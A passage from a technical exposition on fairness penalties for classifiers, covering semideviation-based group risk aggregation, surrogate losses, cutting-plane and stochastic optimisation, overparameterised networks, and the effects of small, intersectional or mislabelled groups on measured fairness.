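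The penalty covers only part of this definition, because it reduces each context to a single number, its risk. Suppose a hospital's classifier sorts patients into "emergency", "urgent" and "routine". Among true emergencies, it correctly labels 40 of 50 patients in each of two groups. It labels the other ten in group 1 "urgent" and the other ten in group 2 "routine", which is far more dangerous. The Crammer–Singer loss depends on the highest wrong score but not on which class has that score, so the two contextual risks can be equal and the penalty zero. A developer could make the loss reflect the danger by requiring a larger margin over "routine" than over "urgent".

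Dentcheva and Tian propose checking the full definition with a chi-square test for each true class, which compares the predictions in each group with those expected if all groups had the same pattern. For the emergencies, the expected number of "urgent" labels is 5 in each group, as is the expected number of "routine" labels. The statistic is 20 with two degrees of freedom, and a value that high would occur in about one in 22,000 samples if the groups had the same pattern. Comparing only the shares of correct predictions would not show the difference between the groups.

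With three classes and a 5% significance level, they declare a classifier fair if all three p-values exceed 0.05/3, or 0.0167. This rule is too generous for small samples, because failing to detect a difference in a small sample is weak evidence that there is none. With 20 patients in each group and the same percentages, the p-value is 0.018, so the hospital's classifier would pass for this class.

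### Equal losses can hide unequal errors

Groups compared within a class can still have equal hinge risks but unequal error rates. Suppose ten people in each of two groups would repay. In group 1, all ten have a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. In group 2, eight have a margin of 1 and no loss, while two have a margin of −1.5 and a loss of 2.5 each. Both groups have an average loss of 0.5, so the middle penalty is zero when $\kappa_{\text{inner}}=0$, even though the true positive rate is 100% in group 1 and 80% in group 2.

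The inner penalty captures part of this difference. The losses in group 1 are all equal, so their upper semideviation is 0, while the upper semideviation in group 2 is 0.4. The contextual risks of groups 1 and 2 are therefore 0.50 and 0.54 with $\kappa_{\text{inner}}=0.1$, and 0.50 and 0.90 with $\kappa_{\text{inner}}=1$. The penalty helps because wrong predictions have larger hinge losses than correct ones, but the semideviation also rises when correct predictions vary only in confidence.

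The groups' losses can also differ when their error rates are equal. If everyone in one group has a margin of 0.5 and everyone in the other has a margin of 1, the classifier makes no errors, but the penalty still pushes training to close the gap in losses. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) gives an example in which the true difference between groups is 0 and the surrogate difference is 0.5. A strict limit on the surrogate difference would therefore exclude a fair classifier.

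A low surrogate loss does limit how much error rates can differ between groups. Every misclassified person has a loss of at least 1, so a context's error rate is never higher than its average loss. If both groups of good applicants have an average loss of at most 0.05, both true positive rates are at least 95% and differ by at most five points. An average loss of 0.5 guarantees only that they differ by at most 50 points.

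Donini and colleagues compare groups using a linear loss, $(1-yf(x))/2$, and bound the error this substitution can introduce. For each group's positive examples, they take the absolute difference between the average score $f(x)$ and the average of its sign, which is 1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. The gap in true positive rates can exceed the gap in linear losses by at most half the sum of these differences over the two groups. For the ten-person groups, the average scores are both 0.5 and the average signs are 1 and 0.6, so the bound is 0.3 and the actual excess is 0.2. The bound explains when the substitution works, but a developer with the data to compute it can also count the errors directly.

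In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call the difference between the true disparity and its surrogate the "surrogate-fairness gap". For demographic parity, they found that unbounded surrogates tend to have larger gaps because of people far from the decision boundary. The hinge loss has the same weakness. One good applicant with a margin of −9 has a loss of 10, which equals the combined loss of twenty correctly approved applicants with margins of 0.5.

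A bounded surrogate limits each person's influence. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, converts any score into a number between 0 and 1 that can stand in for the decision to approve. The sigmoid must also be steep, because $\sigma(t)$ averages 0.62 in both ten-person groups, so the disparity is still hidden. With $\sigma(10t)$, the averages are 0.99 and 0.80, close to the true positive rates.

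Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, recommend steep, bounded surrogates of this kind. They state that if every surrogate value is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1 and the surrogate gap is at most $\epsilon$, the true gap is at most $\epsilon+\gamma$. The correct limit is slightly higher, $(\epsilon+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. For example, suppose all nine people in one group have a surrogate value of 0.1, while in another group one person has 0.9 and eight have 0. Both averages are 0.1, so $\epsilon=0$ and $\gamma=0.1$, which gives a stated limit of 10 percentage points. The approval rates are 0 and 11%, a gap of about 11 points.

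These surrogates are not convex, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution. Khatti and colleagues report that steeper functions did not make their training problems harder to solve. CNACR keeps the convex loss and so guarantees a global minimum, but a developer still has to measure true positive rates on new data to check whether equal risks have produced equal opportunity.

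## Minimising the objective

With a linear classifier and a convex surrogate loss, every local minimum of the penalised objective is a global minimum, so a computer can reliably find the best classifier. Dentcheva and Tian find it by building up an approximation of the objective from tangents. Neural networks need methods that use only a few examples at a time. In a large network, the penalty can also fall to zero during training while the groups' risks still differ widely on new data.

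### Why the problem is convex

Each person's hinge or Crammer–Singer loss is convex in a linear classifier's coefficients, because it is the largest of several linear functions. Each group's risk is an average of these losses, so it is convex too.

The whole objective is convex when the group risks $L_s$ are convex and $\kappa\le1$, even though the penalty depends on the excesses $L_s-\bar L$ and the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. In the dual representation, the objective is the maximum of a family of weighted averages of the group risks, and $\kappa\le1$ ensures that no weight is negative. Each weighted average is therefore convex, and so is their maximum.

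Royset explains that a convex aggregator that is not monotone guarantees a convex problem only if the losses are affine functions of the coefficients. The hinge loss has a bend, so it is not affine and the guarantee does not apply.

### One extra variable per group

Optimisation software usually needs the problem written as variables and constraints. The obvious way is to introduce a variable $u_s$ for each group's excess, where $\vartheta$ stands for the coefficients:

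$$\min_{\vartheta,u}\ \bar L(\vartheta)+\kappa\sum_s p_s u_s\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_s\ge L_s(\vartheta)-\bar L(\vartheta),\quad u_s\ge0.$$

This formulation has the right solution, but a solver for convex problems cannot handle its first constraint. The constraint contains a difference of convex functions, so the set of permitted points may not be convex. In the earlier example with two equal groups, the risks are $t^2$ and 1, so the second group's excess is $(1-t^2)/2$ for $t$ between $-1$ and 1. A value of $u_2=0$ is permitted at $t=-1$ and at $t=1$, but at $t=0$, halfway between them, $u_2$ must be at least 0.5.

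The remedy is a second variable, $r_s$, that bounds each group's risk from above and replaces it everywhere else:

$$\min_{\vartheta,r,u}\ \sum_s p_s r_s+\kappa\sum_s p_s u_s\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_s\ge L_s(\vartheta),\quad u_s\ge r_s-\sum_t p_t r_t,\quad u_s\ge0.$$

The subtraction now involves only plain variables, so that constraint is linear, and $r_s\ge L_s(\vartheta)$ is an ordinary convex constraint.

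The new problem allows $r_s$ to be larger than the true group risk. When $\kappa$ is within its cap, the objective is monotone, so inflating $r_s$ never lowers it and the two problems have the same minimum. With a larger $\kappa$, inflating $r_s$ can lower the objective. In the running example with $\kappa=3$, the true objective is 0.268, but the solver could reach 0.260 by setting $r_A$ to 0.167 instead of 0.10.

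Dentcheva and Tian use one such variable for each class and one for each person's loss. Their objective also includes $\sigma\|v\|^2$, a small multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the thresholds $\gamma$. Without a term like this, training could lower the loss of correctly classified people just by scaling up every score. They note that fixing the length of each class's coefficient vector at 1 would measure errors more properly but make the problem nonconvex.

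With order-1 penalties and the Crammer–Singer loss, minimising the objective is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It can be very large, with $N(n+2)+M$ variables and $N(M+1)$ constraints for $N$ classes, $n$ features and $M$ people. The 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, give 67,860 variables and 600,010 constraints.

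### The cutting-plane method

A tangent to a convex function never lies above it, so each tangent gives a lower bound, called a cut. With many cuts, the highest one at each point closely approximates the function. Dentcheva and Tian call their method "multi-cut" because it uses separate cuts for the individual risks and for the aggregator. For groups, the method works as follows.

1. At the current coefficients, compute each group's risk and its subgradient, which is the slope of the tangent.
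2. Find the weights that give the highest weighted average of these risks.
3. Store a cut for each group risk and one for the aggregator.
4. If the current coefficients improve the objective enough, make them the new centre of the search. Otherwise keep the old centre.
5. Solve a small "master problem", which uses the stored cuts in place of the data, to get new coefficients.
6. Stop if the master problem predicts no further improvement. Otherwise discard the cuts that had no effect on its solution and return to step 1.

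The first step, computing each group's subgradient $g_s$, needs no solver. The subgradient is the average of the contributions from everyone in the group. A person with zero loss contributes zero. Anyone else contributes their feature vector, with a minus sign for the coefficients of their true class and a plus sign for those of the highest-scoring wrong class.

The second step uses the group multipliers derived earlier. In the running example, with order 1 and $\kappa=1$, the worst-case weights are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, so the cut is

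$$\alpha\ \ge\ 0.36\,r_A+0.48\,r_B+0.16\,r_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is the master problem's estimate of the aggregated risk. At the current risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, the right side is 0.196, exactly the objective. If B's risk fell to 0.14, the cut would give 0.1672, slightly below the true value of 0.1678. The method would then add a second cut with the weights that apply there, 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, which gives 0.1678.

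The master problem is

$$\min_{\alpha,r,\vartheta}\ \alpha+\sigma\|v\|^2+\beta\|\vartheta-w\|^2,$$

subject to every stored aggregator cut and to every stored risk cut, $r_s\ge L_s(\vartheta^k)+\langle g_s^k,\vartheta-\vartheta^k\rangle$, where $\vartheta^k$ are the coefficients tried in round $k$. The estimates $\alpha$ and $r_s$ must also be at least zero. The term with $\beta$ keeps the new coefficients near the centre $w$, since the cuts can be very inaccurate far from the points already tried.

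The example from Hashimoto and colleagues can be worked by hand. It has one coefficient, $\theta$, and the group risks are $(\theta-1)^2$ for the 90% majority and $(\theta+1)^2$ for the 10% minority. Minimisation starts at $\theta=0.8$, the result of ordinary training, with order 1, $\kappa=1$, $\beta=0.6$ and $\sigma=0$. A step counts as good enough if it achieves at least half the predicted improvement.

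| Round | θ | Predicted objective | Actual objective | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | | 0.648 | First centre |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.540 | 0.630 | Keep the centre at 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.594 | 0.617 | Move the centre to 0.65 |

The second round overshoots. It lowers the objective by only 0.018, not the 0.108 predicted from the cuts, so the centre does not move. But the new cuts at $\theta=0.50$ correct the approximation, and the third round comes close to the true minimum of 0.616 at $\theta=0.62$. Without the $\beta$ term, the second round would have jumped to $\theta=-0.1$, where the objective is 1.206.

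### Convergence and cost

Dentcheva and Tian prove that the centres converge to an optimal classifier and that $\alpha$ converges to its aggregated risk. They do this by verifying the conditions of a 1986 theorem by Ruszczyński, mainly that an optimal solution exists and that the subgradients stay bounded.

The printed algorithm needs a small correction. Its tests for accepting a step and for stopping compare only the aggregated risks, while the master problem also minimises $\sigma\|v\|^2$. Suppose the first classifier gives everyone zero loss but has needlessly large coefficients. The master problem then predicts a risk of zero, which matches the current risk, so the method stops even though smaller coefficients would lower the full objective. Including $\sigma\|v\|^2$ on both sides of each comparison fixes this.

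The method's main advantage is that the master problem doesn't grow with the amount of data. It has $1+N(n+2)$ variables and, because the method discards inactive cuts, only about as many constraints. For MNIST that means roughly 7,900 of each, whether the developer trains on 1,000 images or 60,000. Only the first step uses the data, and the computation it needs is proportional to the number of people.

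From this, Dentcheva and Tian conclude that the computational effort grows linearly with the size of the data set. Their proof shows this only for a single round and does not bound the number of rounds, which could also depend on the data. The master problem also grows with the number of features, so the method is better suited to data with many people and few features.

### Cuts at three levels

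CNACR combines risks within classes and then across classes, so it needs another set of cuts. The 2026 version by Dentcheva and Tian stores cuts for each context's risk, for each class's aggregator and for the outer aggregator. In the earlier lending example, let $r_{c,s}$ be the risk of group $s$ in class $c$, and $q_c$ the risk of class $c$. The cuts for the two upper levels are

$$q_{\text{repay}}\ge0.75\,r_{\text{repay},1}+0.25\,r_{\text{repay},2},\qquad q_{\text{default}}\ge0.25\,r_{\text{default},1}+0.75\,r_{\text{default},2},$$

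$$\alpha\ge0.28\,q_{\text{repay}}+0.72\,q_{\text{default}}.$$

With context risks of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.125, the class risks are 0.375 and 0.094, and $\alpha$ is 0.1725, as before.

Dentcheva and Tian describe two ways to use these cuts. The first solves a separate problem for each class inside the master problem. The second puts all the cuts into one master problem, which is simpler to program. As before, monotonicity justifies the second method, because raising a class or context variable above its true risk cannot lower the objective. They cite their two-level theorem for convergence instead of giving a new proof. The theorem plausibly extends to three levels because the three-level objective is also convex and has bounded subgradients.

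### Curved boundaries

A linear classifier can separate classes only with flat boundaries. Dentcheva and Tian also derive a kernel version, which allows curved boundaries and keeps the problem convex. This version maps each person's features into a larger space and applies a linear classifier there. The calculation needs only a kernel function $K(x,x')$, which measures how similar two people are.

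In this version, each class's coefficients are a weighted sum of training examples, and the aggregator limits each person's influence on that sum. A person with a positive loss has influence equal to their worst-case weight, while a person with zero loss and margin to spare has none. So in the running example, a misclassified member of C has 2.7 times the influence of a misclassified member of A.

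Minimising the objective takes much more computation, because the quadratic terms involve the similarity of every pair of people. For 60,000 images there are 1.8 billion pairs.

### Why small batches bias the penalty

Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. At each step they draw a small random batch of examples, estimate the slope of the objective from it, and adjust the parameters. This works for the average risk because the batch estimates are correct on average, even if any single one is far off.

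The penalty lacks this property because it takes the positive part of a noisy estimate, which turns errors in one direction into penalties and ignores errors in the other. Suppose two equal groups both have an error rate of 0.20, so the true penalty is zero. In batches with 16 people from each group, the two error rates differ by about 0.11 on average, so the order-1 penalty averages about 0.028. With 1,600 people from each group, it would still average 0.003.

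The estimated slope is also biased, because the batch determines which groups count as above the average, and a group is most likely to be above it when the batch happens to contain its hardest cases. In the running example, the classifier makes no mistakes on group C in about 8% of batches of 50 that include 5 members of C. In those batches, the penalty reduces C's weight even though C is the worst-served group.

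A random batch may contain no examples from a rare group. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers often use to study hair-colour classification. Blond men make up 1,387 of its 162,770 training images, so about a third of random batches of 128 contain none.

### Running averages

Gürbüzbalaban, Ruszczyński and Zhu (2020), in *A Stochastic Subgradient Method for Distributionally Robust Non-Convex Learning*, deal with this bias for the order-1 semideviation taken over individuals, which is CNACR's inner penalty. They write the objective as a function inside a function:

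$$F(x)=f(x,h(x)),\qquad f(x,u)=\mathbb E\big[\ell+\kappa\,(\ell-u)_+\big],\qquad h(x)=\mathbb E[\ell].$$

Here $x$ stands for the parameters and $\ell$ for a random person's loss. If the average loss $u$ were known, one random person's loss would be enough to estimate $f$ without bias. The method therefore keeps a running estimate of $u$. At every step, it moves this estimate towards the newly observed loss and adjusts it for the expected effect of the latest change in parameters.

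If the sampled person's loss is below $u$, the method uses the ordinary gradient. If it is above, the method uses $(1+\kappa)$ times that person's gradient minus $\kappa$ times the gradient of a second, independently drawn person. The subtraction is necessary because changing the parameters also moves the average, and a higher average reduces the excess. Each step needs at most two gradients, compared with one in ordinary training. The method also averages the resulting gradients over time.

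Earlier methods of this kind usually updated the inner estimate on a faster schedule than the parameters, so the developer had two step sizes to tune. *Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures* (Kalogerias and Powell, 2018) gives such a compositional method for convex problems and a broad class of semideviations. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues use a single schedule and prove convergence for nonconvex losses as well, including those of common neural networks. For nonconvex losses, the method converges to a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement, but this point may not be the best solution.

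*Distributionally Robust Learning with Weakly Convex Losses* (Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and Ruszczyński, 2023) gives a simpler version that drops the averaging of slopes. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples to bring a measure of distance from a stationary point below $\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about eight times as many samples.

The penalty on groups needs more than one running average, because each group risk inside the positive part is itself an average. The order-1 penalty has the form $\sum_s p_s\max\{0,g_s\}$ with $g_s=L_s-\bar L$. Optimisation researchers call problems with sums like this, where an outer function acts on a separate average for each term, "finite-sum coupled compositional" problems. *Non-Smooth Weakly-Convex Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (2023) keeps a running estimate for each inner function, and *Stochastic Momentum Methods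 for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (2025) develops methods with momentum, which also reuse part of the previous step's direction.

With five members of group C in each batch, the standard error of C's estimated risk is about 0.22. A running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's estimate reduces this to about 0.05. C's risk is 0.24 above the average across groups, so the smoothed estimate would almost never fall below that average. But a slow running average lags behind when the parameters change quickly.

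### Updating the weights instead

A developer can also avoid the bias by using the dual form and treating the group weights as variables. If the weights are fixed before a batch is drawn, the objective is a weighted average of group risks, and the batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) minimise the worst-group risk this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and call the method group DRO. After each batch, the algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses and then updates the network.

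The same approach would work for the order-1 semideviation if each update also kept the weights within the permitted set, where no group's multiplier exceeds another's by more than $\kappa$. The drawback is that training must then find a balance between two opposing updates instead of minimising a function.

### Smoothing the kink

The order-1 objective has a kink wherever a group's risk equals the average, and much optimisation software works best on smooth functions. Laguel and colleagues show how to smooth CVaR and compute its gradient efficiently. One could smooth the semideviation in a similar way by replacing the positive part $(a)_+$ with $a^2/(2\varepsilon)$ for $a$ between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and with $a-\varepsilon/2$ above that.

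With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\kappa=1$, the multipliers in the running example would be 0.78 for A, 1.18 for B and 1.78 for C, whereas the unsmoothed penalty gives B and C the same multiplier of 1.60. Smoothing therefore also distinguishes small excesses from large ones. But the pressure on a group now fades as its excess approaches zero, so training would normally stop before the risks are exactly equal.

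### When the training loss reaches zero

A large neural network can have enough parameters to fit every training example. If every training loss is zero, every group's training risk is zero and so is the penalty, regardless of the group risks on new data.

The penalty shrinks with the average risk. At order 1, the total excess of the groups above the average equals the total shortfall of those below it. Risks are never negative, so that shortfall cannot exceed the average. The objective therefore lies between $\bar L$ and $(1+\kappa)\bar L$. Once training has reduced the average risk to 0.001, the penalty can add at most another 0.001.

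In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues showed the same problem for the worst-group risk. They trained standard networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs (Waterbirds), classify hair colour (CelebA), and judge whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI). Each group combined a label with a misleading feature. For example, the smallest group in Waterbirds was waterbirds against a land background, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. The table gives test accuracy.

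| Task and training | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
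| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, every network classified at least 99% of every training group correctly, and group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, the worst group gained 17 points, an exception that the paper's discussion does not address. A network can classify every training example correctly and still have small positive losses, which may be why the choice of objective had some effect there.

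Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and early stopping both prevent a network from fitting the training data perfectly. They improved accuracy on the worst group only when combined with group DRO. With ordinary training, they lowered worst-group accuracy on both image tasks, although weight decay lowered it by only about three points on CelebA. When a network could no longer fit all the training examples, its accuracy fell first on the rare group.

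### Why the weights stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result, which covers any method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change at every step. Training with the semideviation penalty is such a method, because the slope of the penalised objective is the slope of the average risk with the group multipliers applied.

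The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds a combination of the examples' feature vectors to the parameters. If these vectors are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the examples exactly. Any weighting of the examples that brings the training loss to zero therefore leads to the same model.

For example, take three parameters that start at zero and two training examples. One has features (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the other has features (0, 1, 0) and target −1. Training ends at (1, −1, 0) whatever the weights, which affect only how fast each of the first two parameters reaches its final value.

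Zhai and colleagues extend the result to classification and to very wide neural networks, where the difference from ordinary training shrinks as the width grows. They also prove that regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably lower performance on the training data, which agrees with the 2019 experiments.

Linear classifiers can have the same problem. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly and $\sigma$ is small enough, the best solution is the one with zero loss and the smallest coefficients, whatever the value of $\kappa$. This is most likely when there are more features than people or when the kernel is flexible.

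### Keeping the penalty active

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, found a similar failure in MinDiff, a fairness penalty in Google's TensorFlow software. MinDiff compares the distributions of scores that two groups receive among people with the positive label. It narrowed the gap in false negative rates for small networks but had almost no effect on large ones, whose gap on the training data had already fallen to zero. They call this an "illusion of fairness". If the groups had different shares of positive labels, a penalty for demographic parity would not fall to zero, because even a perfect classifier would approve them at different rates.

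They then tested four remedies on Waterbirds and CelebA. Smaller batches helped only networks that were just large enough to fit the data. Weight decay, early stopping and "flooding" all improved fairness in larger networks. Early stopping produced the fairest networks on Waterbirds, and flooding did on CelebA. With effective regularisation, large networks were fairer than small ones, so developers concerned about fairness don't have to choose a small network.

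Flooding keeps the average training loss near a chosen level $b$ by replacing $\bar L$ with $|\bar L-b|+b$. Veldanda and colleagues set $b$ to 0.05 or 0.1. Combining flooding with the semideviation penalty would undo the protection against levelling down, because whenever the average risk is below $b$, raising any group's risk lowers the objective for every $\kappa$ up to 1. Weight decay can also leave every group with a higher training loss than necessary, but with weight decay a higher loss never in itself lowers the objective.

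## Small, overlapping, mislabelled and unknown groups

Running averages can smooth out the noise that small batches add to the penalty. But the training data is only a limited sample of the population, and the noise from sampling remains however long training lasts. This noise makes the groups look more unequal than they are, and it grows as the groups become smaller and more numerous. Wrong group labels usually hide part of a real gap.

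### Why measured gaps are too large

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 20% in each of two groups, and the developer has data on 50 people from one and 1,000 from the other. The difference between the two measured error rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{50}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{1000}}\approx0.058.$$

The true difference is zero, but a normal variable with mean zero lies, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations from zero, so the expected absolute gap is about 4.6 percentage points. Almost all of it comes from sampling error in the small group. Doubling the large sample to 2,000 leaves the expected gap at 4.6 points, while doubling the small one to 100 reduces it to 3.3.

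Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that the same happens with any number of groups. As with small batches, the errors don't cancel out. Their proof for the mean absolute deviation also covers the order-1 upper semideviation, which is half as large. For the variance across equally weighted groups, they give the exact size of the error:

$$\text{expected measured variance}=\text{true variance}+\text{average squared standard error}.$$

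With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the last term is 0.0032, so the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, all due to chance. An auditor who divides the same people into 15 age groups and then into 40 language groups would tend to conclude that the classifier treats language groups less equally than age groups, even if the true spread is the same.

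To correct the variance, auditors can subtract the average squared standard error and report zero if the result is negative. They often compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing people from the sample many times and recalculating the result. Redrawing adds a second layer of sampling noise, so for these intervals the term to subtract nearly doubles. In simulations where all groups had the same true accuracy, 95% bootstrap intervals that ignored this second layer never contained the true variance, while intervals that corrected for both layers contained it more than 99% of the time. Lum and colleagues also tested an income classifier on US census data, with 40 groups defined by race and age. The uncorrected interval indicated a real difference in true positive rates, but the corrected one included zero.

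### Training on noise

Sampling noise also affects the group multipliers. In the example with 50 and 1,000 people, share weights and the order-1 penalty with $\kappa=1$ give the small group a multiplier of 1.95 if its measured risk is the higher one and 0.05 if it is the lower one. The true risks are equal, so chance alone determines whether the small group's influence is almost doubled or almost removed at the start of training. If training then closes the measured gap, and the change carries over to new people, the true risks will differ by about as much as the measured risks did.

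*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this "fairness overfitting" and proposes SAFER, which penalises only the part of a gap that chance cannot easily explain. SAFER compares the rate of positive predictions in each subgroup with the rate among everyone else, and subtracts a threshold of 1.96 standard errors from the gap. The standard error also depends on the classifier, so training could lower the penalty by increasing the standard error instead of shrinking the gap. To prevent this, SAFER treats the threshold as a constant when it computes each gradient. It also keeps a small penalty without a threshold, because the main penalty weakens as a gap approaches the threshold.

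The threshold matters most when the penalty is strong and there is little data. On German Credit, with 500 training records and 32 subgroups, a strong penalty left the log loss at about 0.53 with the threshold but raised it to 0.69 without it. A classifier that assigns everyone a probability of one half also has a log loss of 0.69.

The threshold also stops small groups from getting help they need. When the census data is divided by four attributes, subgroups average about five people with the positive label. If the true positive rate elsewhere is 80%, the rate in a subgroup of that size must be more than roughly 35 points lower before the main penalty applies. But with 228 subgroups, about 11 would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if the classifier treated them all alike. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) adjusts its audits for group size and the number of groups tested,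 but SAFER does not yet adjust for the number of groups during training.

### Testing many groups with CVaR

An auditor may want to rule out a gap of $\epsilon$ or more between any group's risk and the average. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, prove that with $N$ groups of equal size and people drawn at random, any test for such a gap needs a sample proportional to $N/\epsilon^2$. With 50,000 people and $\epsilon=0.1$, no test can do this for more than about 200,000 groups, roughly the number that 17 or 18 yes-or-no attributes produce. The limit holds even if the auditor accepts a wrong answer 45% of the time.

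Their alternative is to test the CVaR of the gaps, meaning the average gap in the part of the population whose groups lie furthest from the average. In the running example the gaps are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.24, so the CVaR for a tail of 10% is 0.24. The test uses an inequality that links CVaR to the variance of the group risks:

$$\sum_s p_s\,(L_s-\bar L)^2\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^2.$$

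Here the left side is 0.0084 and the right side is $0.1\times0.24^2$, or about 0.0058. If the variance is close to zero, the CVaR must be small too.

An auditor can estimate the variance without estimating each group's risk. If the auditor draws two people independently from group $s$, the probability that the classifier misjudges both is $L_s^2$. Pairs from many groups therefore give an estimate of the average squared risk, and subtracting the square of the average risk gives the variance. A random sample of $n$ people from $N$ equal groups contains about $n^2/(2N)$ pairs from the same group, so pairs become plentiful once $n$ is well above $\sqrt N$. For a fixed tail and a fixed $\epsilon$, the sample size needed grows with $\sqrt N$ instead of $N$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that no test of CVaR on randomly drawn people can improve on this rate when the groups are equal in size.

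An auditor who can choose whom to test can pick groups at random and take two people from each. If no group is too large, the sample size needed then doesn't depend on the number of groups. In a simulation with 1,024 equal-sized groups, where a fifth had a positive rate of 5% and the rest had 50%, about 100 people were enough to detect the disparity almost perfectly. Subtler gaps need far more data, because the proven bound is proportional to $1/(\epsilon^4(1-\alpha)^2)$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.9$, this expression equals a million, before any constant factor.

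The test needs less data because its guarantee is weaker. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population and has a gap of 0.50 adds only 0.005 to the CVaR over a 10% tail, so the test could easily miss it. The test can also detect that gaps exist without identifying which groups have them. An auditor worried about a particular small group should sample that group directly.

### Combinations of attributes

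Many of these small groups arise because people have several relevant attributes at once. Suppose four groups defined by race and sex are equal in size and have these risks:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| White | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Both races | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The penalty is zero when computed for the two sexes or the two races separately, but across the four combinations of sex and race, the order-1 upper semideviation is 0.075. Researchers call this pattern "fairness gerrymandering".

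Yang, Cisse and Koyejo prove in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* that, for a broad class of criteria, fairness for all combinations of attributes implies fairness for each attribute. Similarly, when the penalty uses share weights, the semideviation over combinations is at least as large as the semideviation over either attribute. This is because women's risk is the weighted average of the risks of Black women and White women, and the excess of an average is never larger than the average of the excesses.

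A developer could instead add one penalty for each attribute. With two attributes and $\kappa=1$ for each, training could lower the objective by raising the risk for a combination that is below the average on both. Capping the sum of the penalty weights at 1, rather than each $\kappa$ separately, prevents this.

Groups defined by combinations of attributes give better protection but are much harder to measure. With $M$ yes-or-no attributes, there are $2M$ groups defined by a single attribute and $2^M$ full combinations. Including combinations that leave some attributes open, such as "women under 40 of any race", raises the number to $3^M$. For ten attributes, these numbers are 20, 1,024 and 59,049.

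Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 20% in every group and is tested on a sample of 10,000 people. If the sample is split into two equal groups, noise alone produces an order-1 semideviation of about 0.0016. With 1,024 equal groups of about ten people each, it produces about 0.05, some thirty times as much. In Yang and colleagues' guarantees, the error in the measured unfairness also depends on the size of the smallest group. Leaving out small groups would reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalise the people in them.

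### Wrong group labels

Suppose two groups of equal size have true risks $L_1$ and $L_2$, and a fraction $q$ of the labels in each group is wrong. If these errors are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the people recorded as group 1 are a mixture of $1-q$ from group 1 and $q$ from group 2. The measured risks are

$$\tilde L_1=(1-q)L_1+qL_2,\qquad \tilde L_2=qL_1+(1-q)L_2,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

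$$\tilde L_1-\tilde L_2=(1-2q)\,(L_1-L_2).$$

With 20% of the group labels flipped, the measured gap in risk between two groups is 60% of the true gap. For example, true risks of 0.10 and 0.40 are measured as 0.16 and 0.34. The order-1 semideviation falls from 0.075 to 0.045, so $\kappa=1$ has the same effect as $\kappa=0.6$ would with correct labels.

The gap shrinks more when the groups differ in size, because mislabelled people from the majority make up more of the recorded minority. If the minority's true share is 10% and 20% of labels in each group are wrong, the recorded minority is 26% of the population, and fewer than a third of the people in it truly belong to the minority. The measured gap is 28% of the true one. The order-1 semideviation still falls to exactly 60% of its true value, because the product of the recorded shares rises from 0.09 to 0.192 and partly offsets the smaller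 gap. For two groups with error rates $q_1$ and $q_2$, mislabelling always multiplies the order-1 semideviation by $1-q_1-q_2$, as long as this factor is positive.

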